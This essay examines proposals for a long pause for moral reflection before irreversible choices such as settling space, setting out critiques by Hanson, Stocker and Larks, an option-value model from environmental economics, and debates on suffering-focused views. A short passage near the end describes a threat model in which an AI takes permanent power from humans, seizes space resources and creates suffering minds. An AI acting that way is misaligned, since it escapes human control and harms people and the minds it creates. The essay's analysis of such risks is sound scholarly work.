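Vinding wants people to reflect more now. He suggests that anyone who hopes to improve the world should spend a year thinking about fundamental values, a year on the most important problems and a year on ways of tackling them, which would take less than a tenth of a 40-year career. He worries that people will put off both this thinking and urgent action in the hope of a better time that never comes. Urgent action and efforts to delay irreversible choices may also overlap. If careless settlement of space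 is a likely route to the worst futures, a campaign to delay it is already time-sensitive work to prevent them.

### Relief in the meantime

Relieving much of the suffering that critics mention requires no irreversible choice. Closing factory farms is reversible, so a pause would still allow people to do it immediately. Vinding says that we need no further research to know that these farms are bad. A pause would also allow people to meet other urgent claims by feeding people in a famine, treating victims of violence, and paying redress to people whom a state has wronged.

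A society might still neglect them, and might do so more easily if people kept telling themselves that moral questions were on hold. That would be a fault in how people carried out the pause, and plans to relieve suffering in the meantime are meant to guard against it.

It is also hard to say what counts as irreversible. Wiping out the parasite that causes malaria would be permanent, but hardly anyone would want to wait 10,000 years to do it. Advocates of reflection have much larger choices in mind, and they need to say so. Waiting can also be irreversible for the people it affects. A reflection-first plan is meant to preserve humanity's options, but a patient who dies waiting for a deferred treatment has none left.

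### When delay is a gain

People who hold a suffering-focused view still have to consider scale. Vinding suggests that wild animals suffer far more in total than animals in factory farms, and that future catastrophes may involve far more suffering than either. If the number of victims matters, and it doesn't matter when they live, preventing s-risks tends to come first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause of 100 centuries prolongs one unit of suffering per century, or 100 units in total, and that the worst kind of future would contain a billion. The pause then reduces expected suffering if it lowers the chance of that future by more than one in ten million. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible would make the same calculation with happiness in place of suffering. So a person who cares most about suffering and counts the far future equally can't object to a pause on the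 basis of present misery alone. They would have to argue that the pause would do little to prevent something worse.

She may even gain from the delay itself. Knutsson and Vinding see empty space as "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful", with no potential going to waste. If settlers would bring suffering with them, she can count the galaxies that drift out of reach during a pause as a gain, because nobody will ever suffer there. The gain is tiny, since on Ord's estimate so few galaxies are lost. She would gain far more if the pause led people to settle less of space, or to settle it more carefully. If they ended up doing what they would have done anyway, she would have gained little in return for 10,000 years of suffering on Earth that deferred measures could have relieved.

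### Who still has a complaint

None of this answers the objection for someone who thinks he owes most to the people around him. Knutsson and Vinding mention that some suffering-focused views give priority to one's own relatives and community. For example, a father might have a daughter with a painful inherited disease. If the only cure would also change the genes she passes on, humanity would defer it along with other permanent changes to human nature. The father doesn't think that preventing misery in another galaxy could make up for his daughter's suffering, and he takes no comfort in people being free to close factory farms. If he is right about what he owes her, the objection still holds.

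Person-affecting views also support the objection in similar cases, especially when the pause delays a treatment for ageing. So do duties of rescue, wherever only a deferred technology could save someone. An advocate of reflection can answer many of these complaints by exempting medical treatments from the pause. That makes the plan fairer to the father, but it allows some permanent changes to human nature sooner, when the pause was meant to give people time to think about such changes.

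## The objection that enforcing a pause favours stasis

If humanity exempts medical treatments from a pause, somebody has to decide what counts as a treatment and stop people from doing everything else. Any pause that lasts for generations needs enforcement of this kind, because some people will always want to go ahead. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the enforcement could leave the world permanently static.

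### How a pause could become permanent

Hanson starts from the idea that people's ordinary choices influence one another and tend to move in the same direction. Within a few decades they add up to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost. For example, a family that buys a car can later sell it. But once most families own one, shops move to the edge of town, bus companies cut their routes, and builders put up houses that people can reach only by road. Fifty years later, people would have to rebuild the town to do without cars, although nobody decided that it should depend on them.

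A pause on irreversible change would also have to prevent changes such as towns becoming dependent on cars, which happen everywhere. Hanson contrasts these with nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics, which are exceptional and localised dangers. Inspectors can count warheads, but to prevent car dependence, an authority would have to control what people buy and where they build, in every country, for centuries. Hanson thinks coordination on that scale "really would deserve the name 'world government'".

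Ord wants to avoid such a government. In passages that Hanson quotes from *The Precipice*, Ord warns that a world with a single point of control could become totalitarian or lock in bad values. He guesses that a "bare minimum" of binding international rules would be enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. But that guess is about reaching existential security, and Hanson argues that the long reflection would need far more control than that.

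Centuries of such control would also change what people want. They would get used to a static world in which everyone discusses values, and many would come to see it as proper or even ideal. This is plausible because for most of prehistory tools hardly changed within a lifetime, and people presumably thought that was normal.

Finally, if ending the pause requires a strong consensus, a small group can block it. Under a rule requiring 90% agreement, just over a tenth of the population could keep the pause going, and after several centuries the people who like it may be the majority anyway. The pause would then have become the kind of lock-in that its advocates wanted to prevent, which Hanson calls a very real possibility.

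How far a pause favours stasis depends largely on the rules for ending it. Ord's condition is that humanity be sufficiently confident in the broad shape of its aims, which need not require a vote that a tenth of the population can block. A pause could also expire on a fixed date unless 90% of people voted to renew it, which would give the blocking power to those who wanted to move on. MacAskill's suggested ban on settling other star systems before 2100 has a fixed end date. But an end date helps little if the government enforcing the pause is strong enough to ignore it.

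### Choices that come before the pause

Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity can't make itself safe without first making some of the choices it wanted to reflect on. His main example is nuclear war. The technology is fairly well understood, so the danger comes mostly from politics. Removing that danger might take a global government, or one dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to have either is the sort of question people would want to settle during the reflection.

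The same goes for human enhancement, if people enhance their minds before they start reflecting. Stocker suggests that humanity may by then have put the best future out of reach. He also thinks people might keep up a long pause only if they lived long enough to see it end. In that case, humanity would have to choose very long lives before considering whether they were a good idea.

These early choices would matter less if people could reverse them later. Stocker thinks they might be able to repair environmental damage, but he doubts that they could undo human enhancement or certain political reforms. They also might not want to reverse their choices. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and philosophers during the pause might defend whatever made their own society possible. Stocker imagines a humanity that reaches the pause only by creating and destroying trillions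 of conscious AI systems. Philosophers who owed their comfort to that would have a strong motive to conclude that such minds don't matter. This matters for s-risks because it would keep people from recognising one of the worst things they could do on a larger scale.

Stocker's objection is much stronger against the longest pauses. It addresses a version of the plan in which extinction risk falls to "basically zero", but Ord requires only that the risk be low and stay low. For a pause of five centuries, a steady risk of 1% per century would probably be low enough. That would be a huge improvement on this century's risk, which Ord puts at about one in six, but treaties and safer laboratories might conceivably achieve it without a world government. A pause of a million years would need a risk very close to zero, and probably much more drastic institutions to keep it there.

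### Thinking in a stagnant world

Even if humanity could reach a pause and later end it, people might not think well during it. Larks (2022) argues in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that halting material progress could make people worse at reasoning, including about morality.

Armies that misunderstand the world lose battles, and firms that misunderstand it lose money. Larks thinks this pressure rewards careful thought. People who learn to follow long chains of reasoning in engineering can use that skill in moral philosophy, and a society that needs engineers will respect it. Without the pressure, ideas may spread because they are fun to believe or because believers punish doubters. Larks thinks this already happens more in universities, where careers depend on colleagues' opinions, than in businesses, which have to sell things.

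An economy that has stopped growing would make matters worse. One group could gain only at another's expense, so people would use moral arguments to claim a larger share. Two villages on the same river, for example, would each recruit philosophers to argue that it deserved the water. Their arguments would be propaganda, because each village would have chosen its conclusion in advance.

MacAskill has suggested migration as a check on this kind of self-deception, because if people can move fairly freely, where they choose to live is some evidence of which societies are better. But he also considers limiting each country's population so that no culture can dominate the rest. Larks points out that a country at its limit would have to turn people away. Migration would then stop providing evidence about the places where people most wanted to live.

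Larks offers little evidence for the central claim. The main historical example is Japan, which largely closed itself to the outside world for more than two centuries without, as far as Larks knows, making any great advance. But nobody in Japan was attempting a long reflection, and one country is weak evidence of what a whole world would do. Competition also has a poor record on moral questions. Athens fought and traded constantly while keeping slaves, and slave traders later competed hard with one another for centuries. Larks anticipates this reply and so rests the argument mainly on the habits of thought that competition encourages. Lukas Gloor, responding to Larks, thinks people with no need to compete might reflect more carefully, or might adopt extreme values that they could never live by in ordinary life.

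Larks also admits to attacking a harsh interpretation of the plan, since it isn't clear that a long reflection would forbid economic growth. MacAskill's societal primary goods include abundance and technological capability. A ban on leaving the solar system would eventually limit growth, but perhaps not soon. At 2% a year, an economy grows about 20,000-fold in 500 years, while the Sun gives off trillions of times more energy than people now use. In 10,000 years, the same rate would multiply the economy by about 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth at that rate in anything made of matter would have to stop with or without a pause.

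Larks concludes that people should reflect while the economy advances and humanity spreads through space. The worry about stagnation is a good reason to keep the economy going, but a much weaker reason to start settling other galaxies, since people can trade, compete and build things in one solar system.

### Which values lose and which gain

A strict pause would hurt people who value growth, experimentation and competition, because it would stop much of what they admire in the present world.

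Enforcing a pause would also hurt people who believe in local self-government. Ord counts giving people the freedom to adopt many new biological forms among the bold steps that need confidence beforehand. Suppose everyone in an island community agreed to give their children gills. They might think this is nobody else's business, but a world authority would forbid it because the change could become permanent.

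People who dislike novelty could lose too, if their traditions include ways of changing. For example, the elders of a religious community might develop its law through rulings that each build on the last. No single ruling changes much, but over three centuries the community's way of life becomes quite different. If an authority stopped small changes from adding up, the elders would need approval from outsiders who didn't share their faith to keep developing the law this way.

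An enforced pause would benefit people who are content with the world as it is, people who want to leave other planets untouched, and people who regard public deliberation as a large part of a good life. It would also favour the values that were already dominant when it began, because rival values would have fewer ways to overtake them.

If the pause never ended, some moral views would lose far more than others. A total utilitarian would lose almost all the happy lives she hoped to see across the galaxies. Someone whose overriding concern was s-risk might think a world confined to one solar system was among the better outcomes, since its suffering could never spread further. But she would also have more reason than anyone to fear a cruel world government, because it would have no neighbours who could overthrow it.

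### Narrower pauses

Advocates can answer Hanson by deferring only changes that are irreversible in principle and allowing others, such as towns filling up with cars. That would remove most of the policing. A starship would be hard to build in secret, so a ban on launching one might need little more than the inspections that countries already accept for nuclear weapons. Other bans would be far more intrusive. A clinic could edit the genes of embryos in a rented office, so inspectors would need the right to enter almost any building to stop this everywhere.

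The reply also creates a problem for the plan, because small changes would keep adding up, and after 10,000 years people might have no practical way back to values they had given up one step at a time. Hardly anything except extinction is irreversible in principle, since even settlers in another galaxy could decide to stop and let their colonies die out. Advocates therefore have to include some changes that people could reverse only with great difficulty, and somebody has to decide how difficult a reversal must be for a change to count.

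A much shorter pause would also avoid many of Hanson's problems. After twenty years, most adults would still remember life before the pause and could compare it with life during it. Stocker considers a reflection lasting only a few days. All the people who have ever lived have performed roughly 10³⁶ mental computations, while a computer the size of a planet could perform about 10⁴² every second, enough to repeat all the thinking in human history a million times a second. Stocker objects that humanity would still have to build the machine first, and might make terrible choices on the way. He also doubts that moral philosophy is mostly computation. Thucydides wanted to write a history that would last for all time, but he could write it only because he had lived in a particular place under particular pressures.

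Advocates could also replace one long pause with the continuing reflection that Owen Cotton-Barratt has suggested. As Arel describes it in *Viatopia and Buy-In* (2025), people would think carefully before each large step. This would greatly reduce the danger of stasis. But it would let humanity take some irreversible steps while deep moral questions remained open, so it would give less protection against a mistake nobody has noticed.

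Another reply is that change without a plan also favours some values over others. MacAskill warns in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that a society with no positive vision will get whatever markets and geopolitics produce. A peaceful country may lose to an aggressive one even if its values are much better. One commenter on the essay thought that markets might be the best route to a good future if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Another answered that a market can be perfectly efficient while billions of people remain poor, so a good future may also require large-scale redistribution of wealth.

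Hanson himself doesn't trust cultural change to turn out well. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries about a capable world government that keeps its residents happy and prevents rivals from arising, while "cultural drift" shrinks humanity towards extinction. He would find it hard to claim that drift is fair to every view.

But showing that drift is unfair doesn't show that a pause would be fairer. Under drift, a way of life that dies out in one country may survive in another, whereas suppression by a single authority may end it everywhere at once. The comparison with drift helps the case for a ban on launching starships much more than the case for a world government that supervises everyday life.

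### Whether anyone could bring a pause about

Some people would have a lot to gain by breaking a pause. Stocker points out that the first group to explore the galaxy might expect a reward large enough to outweigh the added risk of a terrible future. Suppose ten groups are able to leave, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any given century. The pause would then have about a 60% chance of lasting five centuries, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

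Stocker thinks that the more likely somebody is to break the pause, the less anyone gains by keeping it, which makes a break more likely still, until the chance of completing the pause falls to zero. But the chance need not fall that far. Suppose a group values a completed pause at 100, breaking the pause first at 60, and being second at nothing. It does better to wait as long as it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that everyone else will wait too. Trust could therefore sustain such a pause, though every new generation would have to maintain that trust. Stocker expects that only authoritarian institutions could manage this, which brings back Hanson's worry.

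Arel is more hopeful. He divides the political problem into persuading people to reflect before they make large changes and getting them to act on the results. He thinks most people are satisfied once they have what they need, so the abundance that advanced AI could provide might make some restrictions easy to accept. Even if he is right about most people, one ambitious group would be enough to break a pause. Arel also recognises that a country that held back alone could fall behind, so he wants international cooperation.

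In 2026, people in the AI industry were arguing about much shorter delays. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies slow down to gain "an extra year or two", mainly to make AI safer. President Trump refused, and a Chinese newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold China back, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei was calling an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called for many years of slowdown and a deal with China, but again for the sake of safety. Ord's long reflection would begin only after the danger had passed, so its advocates would have to ask people to accept a much longer delay without that reason for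 it.

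## Comparing the cost of delay with the cost of a mistake

Much of the dispute about a pause is about whether the delay or a permanent mistake would do more harm. Economists have had a way to compare such losses since the 1970s, when they began studying how to value a wilderness whose future worth is unknown.

### The value of finding out first

The classic treatment is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, which Sunstein retells in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), officials must decide whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers. If they keep the forest, they can still sell the timber later, but they can't get the forest back once it is logged. Logging now therefore destroys the chance to decide later with better information. Arrow and Fisher called the value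 of that information quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

An official who compares only the average benefits of logging and preservation leaves this value out. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a kind of tax on development, which she should subtract from the benefits of logging before making the comparison. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that she doesn't have to dislike risk to make this correction. Even someone who enjoys risk does better on average if she can log only when it turns out to be worthwhile.

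Quasi-option value is never negative, but it can be too small to justify waiting. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the example of a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal odds. Going ahead today is worth 1 on average. If the investor waits one period to learn the payoff, she invests only if it is 4, so she gains 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. If she values benefits in the next period at 80% of their value today, waiting is worth 1.2, and she should wait. At 60%, waiting is worth only 0.9, and she should go ahead at once. Quasi-option value is still 0.3 in that case, because the information would help her if she waited.

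Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a different measure, which is net of the cost of waiting. It is the value of the investor's best plan when she is free to wait, minus the value of her best now-or-never choice. In Traeger's example it is 0.2 if she counts later benefits at 80%, and zero if she counts them at 60%. A positive value means that she should wait, all things considered. Fisher argued that this measure was equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger reports that Mensink and Requate later showed otherwise. An advocate who shows that humanity would learn something during a pause has shown that the pause has quasi-option value, but not that it is worth the cost of delay.

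### When other people make the final decision

The investor in Traeger's example can act on whatever she learns, but someone who holds a particular moral view may not be able to, because other people will decide what humanity does after the pause.

Suppose a woman is considering whether humanity should begin an irreversible project, such as settling other galaxies. By the standards of her own moral view, the project has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100, so going ahead now has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20. If humanity instead waits until she knows which value is correct, and then does as she recommends, it will go ahead only if the project is good. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 60 − C, where C is the value lost through the delay, by her own standards. She should favour waiting if C is less than 40.

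But humanity may not do as she recommends. Let r be the probability that it does (this has nothing to do with the r in Bostrom's formula, which was a rate), and suppose that otherwise it goes ahead regardless. Waiting is then worth

60r + 20(1 − r) − C = 20 + 40r − C.

Since going ahead now is worth 20, she gains from the pause only if C is less than 40r. That limit is 40 if the deciders are certain to heed her, 20 if the chance is one in two, and 4 if it is one in ten. So if C is 10, she should support the pause in the first two cases and oppose it in the third, although her moral view and what she expects to learn are the same in all three.

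### People who dislike the default

Now suppose her brother is more pessimistic and gives the project only a 40% chance of being worth +100. For him, going ahead is worth 40 − 60 = −20. If humanity waits and heeds him, it goes ahead only in the good case, which is worth 40 − C. If it heeds him with probability r and otherwise goes ahead, waiting is worth

40r − 20(1 − r) − C = −20 + 60r − C.

He gains from the pause if C is less than 60r, so he can accept a delay 1.5 times as costly as his sister can.

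| Chance of being heeded (r) | Highest acceptable cost for the sister | Highest acceptable cost for the brother |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 6 |

The quasi-option value itself is 40 for both of them. Without learning anything, the brother would choose to drop the project, which is worth 0, and with full information he would get 40. The other 20 comes from stopping a project he already expected to be bad. Traeger finds the same split in a project with an expected value of −¼, where an investor gains ¼ just by not carrying it out. The Dixit-Pindyck measure leaves this gain out because an investor who expects a loss can refuse without a pause. The brother can't refuse on his own, so a pause may be his only chance to stop the project.

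With these payoffs, being heeded after the pause is worth 100 times the probability a person assigns to the project being bad. Someone certain that it is bad would gain 100, none of it from learning. Someone certain that it is good would gain nothing, and any loss from delay would leave him worse off. A pause is therefore worth most to people who already oppose what would otherwise happen. Its effects are not neutral, even if everyone has the same chance of being heeded and loses the same amount through delay.

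However, the brother's extra gain depends on somebody being about to settle other galaxies. If nobody was going to, he would have had nothing to stop.

### One pause, different answers

Let Q, the value of learning, be everything someone expects to gain if humanity decides after reflection and follows what her view then recommends, compared with what would have happened otherwise. (The name slightly overstates the role of learning, because for the brother a third of Q comes from stopping the project.) In general, a pause is worth having by the standards of a moral view if C is less than r times Q.

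This condition will usually hold for a total utilitarian. If a 10,000-year pause would put only 0.0002% of galaxies out of reach, as Ord's estimate implies, and reflection would improve the future by 1% when the deciders heed her, she should accept the pause as long as r is more than one in 5,000.

For the father whose daughter has a painful inherited disease, C includes most of what he cares about if humanity defers the only cure. A wiser decision about other galaxies adds little to Q by his standards. If C is greater than Q, the pause is wrong for him whatever the value of r, because r is a probability and can't be more than 1. Even the promise of a great deal of influence over the final decision would give him no reason to agree to the pause.

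For someone who mainly fears that settlers will spread suffering through space, Q may be enormous. In the earlier example, there are 100 units of suffering during the pause and a billion in the worst kind of future. If she thinks the default has a 1% chance of leading to that future, and that humanity would avoid it by heeding her, Q is ten million. The pause is then worth it if r is more than one in 100,000, though she will want a much better chance if she distrusts arguments from such tiny probabilities. If she welcomes empty space so much that C is negative, the pause is good by her standards even if nobody will ever listen to her.

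The same pause can therefore be right by the standards of one view and wrong by those of another, without anyone having miscalculated.

### Which losses are irreversible

Sunstein shows that the word "irreversible" is hard to restrict to the very large choices that advocates of reflection have in mind. He writes that "any death, of any living creature, is irreversible". Time runs in one direction, so even someone who plays tennis instead of working can never get that afternoon back.

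A useful definition of irreversibility has to be narrower. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), calls a change to the climate irreversible when returning to the original state is impossible, or extremely difficult and costly. But permanence alone is a poor reason for caution. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, yet nobody proposes special precautions against it. He thinks a permanent change must also be for the worse, and fairly large, to justify caution.

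Deaths and years of agony during a pause can't be undone and would easily meet both conditions, so advocates of a pause need another way to distinguish these harms from lock-in.

The best distinction is that humanity could abandon a pause that was going badly. Doing so wouldn't bring back anyone who had died, but it could prevent further deaths, whereas people living under a regime that nobody can overthrow would go on suffering from the original mistake. This difference in how much harm follows makes Q larger, but it gives no reason to leave the deaths out of C.

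Sunstein also identifies another sense in which people call a loss irreversible. If tigers die out, people have lost something unique, and neither money nor extra elephants would replace it. He means that people don't value tigers on the same scale as money, not that tigers are infinitely valuable. Most parents think of their children this way. The father might therefore refuse to put a number on his daughter's life, and then he couldn't compare C with r times Q. He might still support the pause, since a civilisation or a way of life can be unique too.

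### Precaution in both directions

The precautionary principle may seem to favour a pause. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. An advocate of reflection could likewise argue that humanity should guard against lock-in without waiting for proof that it would be bad.

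But the Rio principle is a warning against postponement. Sunstein sums up the attitude behind it as "act, then learn" rather than "wait and learn". Someone who wants to alter a species' genes so that fewer of its young starve could appeal to the same principle. The animals are suffering serious and irreversible harm, and the advocates of a pause want to postpone the remedy because they aren't yet certain it is right.

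In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that anyone who tried to take precautions against everything would have to rule out every option, "including no step at all". A country that burns less coal to protect the climate may build more nuclear power stations, which bring their own permanent dangers. Similarly, a pause protects people against one kind of permanent loss but exposes them to another.

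Defenders of precaution answer that the risks are often very unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* accepts that both options are risky if the alternative to offshore drilling is nuclear power. But if the alternative is saving energy, it argues, drilling risks a catastrophe while saving energy risks almost nothing. This is a good reply, and it helps the case for narrow pauses because many patients could die if humanity defers gene therapy, but none will die because it waits until 2100 to launch a starship.

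Critics also call weak versions of the precautionary principle trivial. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) records the objection that nobody demands certainty before acting anyway. A weak version of the case for reflection has the same fault. Almost everyone can agree that humanity should take the possibility of a permanent moral mistake seriously, but may still disagree about whether to wait.

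Sunstein himself wants to keep a form of precaution, which he describes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) as paying "a premium to freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. This is very close to what a reflection-first plan proposes. The premium can be too high, however, and by the standards of a given view the insurance is worth at most r times Q. A pause also differs from ordinary insurance because people like the father's daughter would bear the premium mostly to protect others.

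### Two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy

Climate economists have studied a similar conflict. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considers a society that is still learning how harmful its pollution is. The society has a reason to emit less now, because it may not be able to undo the damage. But it also has a reason to spend less on pollution-control equipment now, because it can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be fairly harmless.

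Pindyck writes in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) that these reasons "work in opposite directions". He describes an earlier model by Kolstad in which pollution is permanent. If society can recover the costs of controlling it, then the faster society learns, the less it should emit at the start. If it can't recover some of those costs, uncertainty may justify either higher or lower emissions at the start.

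A pause has costs of the second kind, since a patient who dies because of the delay can't be compensated. Humanity would learn something by waiting, but deciding whether to wait also requires estimating the losses on each side. For climate change, *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* found that the risk of irreversible environmental damage usually outweighed the risk of wasted investment. That study used a model of the climate and the economy. Nobody has comparable data on moral reflection, so any figures for r and Q are guesses.

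In the climate literature, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. A pause with a fixed end date has a similar attraction, because it limits how much people can lose before they review the costs.

### What the model leaves out

The example of the brother and sister assumes that reflection reveals the whole truth, but in Pindyck's own model information keeps arriving and uncertainty about the future never goes away. Suppose that reflection gives the right answer only 80% of the time, whether the project is good or bad. For the sister, acting on that answer is worth 48 − 8 = 40, so Q falls from 40 to 20. For the brother, it is worth 32 − 12 = 20, which is 40 better than going ahead, so Q falls from 60 to 40. If reflection is right only 60% of the time, Q is zero for her but still 20 for him. A pause can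 therefore be valuable to someone who wants to stop the default even if people learn nothing useful from it.

Waiting may also be a poor way to learn. Fisher and Hanemann discuss cases in which people can get the information they need only by starting the project. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of plants without clearing the forest. If people can discover the value of a new way of life only by living it, they have a reason to try it on a small scale, ideally in a way that lets them stop.

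The sister's calculation also assumes that the deciders will carry out the original project if they ignore her. But they might change their minds during the pause and choose something she thinks much worse. If that alternative is worth −100 to her, waiting is worth 60r − 100(1 − r) − C. She would then need more than a 62.5% chance of being heeded, even if the delay had no cost.

Real pauses also involve more than one all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that some standard conclusions need to change when people can choose how much to develop. A pause might cover starships, gene therapy and world government, each with its own C and Q. The father could reject the whole package and still accept a pause on starships.

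Finally, C and Q are comparable only within a single moral view. Suppose that a pause is worth +19 to a total utilitarian and −10 to the father. We can't add these numbers to find out whether the pause does more good than harm, because the father could double all his numbers without changing which choice is best on his view in any situation. The total would then fall from +9 to −1. Scoring every view from 0 for its worst possible outcome to 100 for its best would prevent this, but it would treat someone who thinks very little is at stake the same as someone who thinks everything is, a judgement many people would reject.

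## Whether views focused on suffering keep a say after the pause

Someone who cares most about preventing severe suffering may gain a lot from a pause, but only if the people who decide afterwards take suffering seriously. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have argued for years about whether such a person can count on that. They mostly asked whether that person should help prevent human extinction, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a pause.

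### The option of staying home

If people spread through space, the future could contain far more suffering than today's world. Someone focused on reducing suffering might therefore doubt that humanity's survival is good news. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes a reply, credited to MacAskill, that extinction is irreversible, whereas if humanity survives, wiser descendants could still decide not to spread through space.

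Lukas Gloor writes in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor 2018) that some people find this argument very convincing. They would make preventing extinction a top priority even for someone who sees only a 1% to 20% chance that good futures are enormously valuable. Gloor thinks this gives the option far too much weight.

### Why the option goes unused

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, list what later people would need in order to choose, for moral reasons, not to settle space. They would need good values, a sound idea of what settling space would be like, a willingness to act on moral reasons even when settling would be very profitable, and enough coordination that no group left. If they fell short on any of these, settlement would go ahead, so a little progress on each may achieve nothing.

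People who met all these conditions would probably settle space fairly humanely if they settled it at all. The futures with the most suffering are likely to be controlled by people or machines that don't care about suffering, or that want it, and they would never use the option. Gloor makes the same objection to working for survival alone, which is that people would use the option mainly where it was least needed.

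Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose that a suffering-focused view is correct, and that the future is equally likely to be controlled by good people or indifferent ones. Settlement by the good people would be worth −10 and settlement by the indifferent ones −100, which averages −55. The option lets the good people choose not to settle, which changes their outcome from −10 to 0 but only raises the average to −50, so about 91% of the expected harm remains.

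An example with three futures shows the pattern more fully. The numbers are again invented.

| Future | Probability | Suffering if people settle space | Chance that they use the option | Expected suffering | Suffering the option removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 10 | 90% | 5 | 4.5 |
| Indifferent | 40% | 1,000 | 1% | 400 | 4 |
| Hostile | 10% | 10,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 1,405 | 8.5 |

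The overall chance that somebody uses the option is about 45%, but the option removes only 0.6% of the expected suffering, because people are least likely to use it where there is most suffering to prevent. If the chance were 45% in each of the three futures, the option would remove about 640 units instead of 8.5. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the hostile future to the careful one would remove about 100 units, or twelve times as much as the option does now.

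Nobody knows the real figures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model in which the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option was worth 0.07. Rozendal (2019) judged option value "neither clearly positive, nor big" in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*.

### Distance and loss of control

Humanity could also survive and become wise without being able to act on its wisdom. DiGiovanni points out that if people start to settle space before they have reflected enough, their settlements may be too far apart to coordinate. A settlement that sent a question to another 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for the answer. Suppose philosophers on Earth discovered that a certain kind of computer program suffers. A settlement that far away might run billions of these programs for a thousand years before the news arrived,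 and might then ignore it.

DiGiovanni's other example is AI that permanently takes power from humans. Gloor explains how such systems might cause enormous suffering without malice. An AI with almost any large goal would have a reason to settle space, because the resources there would help it achieve that goal. It might then create minds that suffer, as workers or in research simulations, whenever this helped even slightly. If its goals were locked in, later human reflection would make no difference.

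This makes the original choice between survival and extinction less clear. An AI that killed everyone might go on to fill the galaxy itself. Gloor also guesses that 80% to 93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay space settlement, because the survivors would rebuild, perhaps with worse values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that if humans disappeared, another species might eventually settle space and treat its victims worse than humans would. Gloor says that people with suffering-focused views should not make extinction more likely and should look for ways to reduce suffering that others can support.

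### Careful people who accept suffering

A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a forum post that collects these criticisms, doubts that a future shaped by careful reflection would be safe. People could reflect for centuries and still accept enormous s-risks for the sake of enormous benefits. They could decide that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, punish outsiders and dissenters severely, or value free will more than preventing harm. The commenter imagines machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips but first reflect at length on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Even if the machines were sincere, their reflection wouldn't help anyone who didn't want paperclips.

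Gloor describes a less exotic case, a near-paradise in which 99% of people flourish and 1% live in constant misery. If it had a trillion inhabitants, ten billion would be miserable, more than the number of people alive today. A total utilitarian could think carefully about this future and still consider it close to the best possible. The woman would consider it a catastrophe, even though nobody had been careless or cruel.

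Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful about later people's values. They think people can care about so many different things that those who don't share our values would mostly want things we find neutral, and would rarely want exactly what we hate. Today's factory farmers want to sell meat and have no wish to hurt animals. If kindness required little enough sacrifice, even slight concern for the minds that people create could prevent most of their suffering. But factory farming also shows how much harm people can do without wanting to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say their argument is less relevant to anyone whose considered values differ sharply from most people's, as the woman's might.

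Whether she has a complaint about the near-paradise depends partly on how sure she is of her own view. If she thinks it has only an even chance of being right, she may take the deliberators' conclusion as evidence that she was wrong, but if she is certain, they have overruled her. The commenter says the option argument works best when the person whose options stay open is also the one who will choose. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise think the option is worth more to people who are mainly unsure which moral view is correct, and much less to people who doubt that their successors will be altruistic. People who are undecided about suffering therefore have more to gain from a promise of reflection than people who are convinced.

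### When the option is worth more

Gloor still thinks the option makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, and he lists three considerations in the option's favour.

One is that careful people may still have some risk of severe suffering left to reduce. This deserves more weight than he gives it if the case for reflection is right about moral mistakes. Well-meaning settlers could be as wrong as Aristotle was about slavery, and cause suffering on a huge scale by failing to notice who was suffering. If the careful future in the table contained 1,000 units of suffering instead of 10, and reflection still led people to stay home 90% of the time, the option would remove about 24% of all expected suffering. So the critics' argument is much weaker against anyone who thinks decent people make terrible mistakes that reflection would correct.

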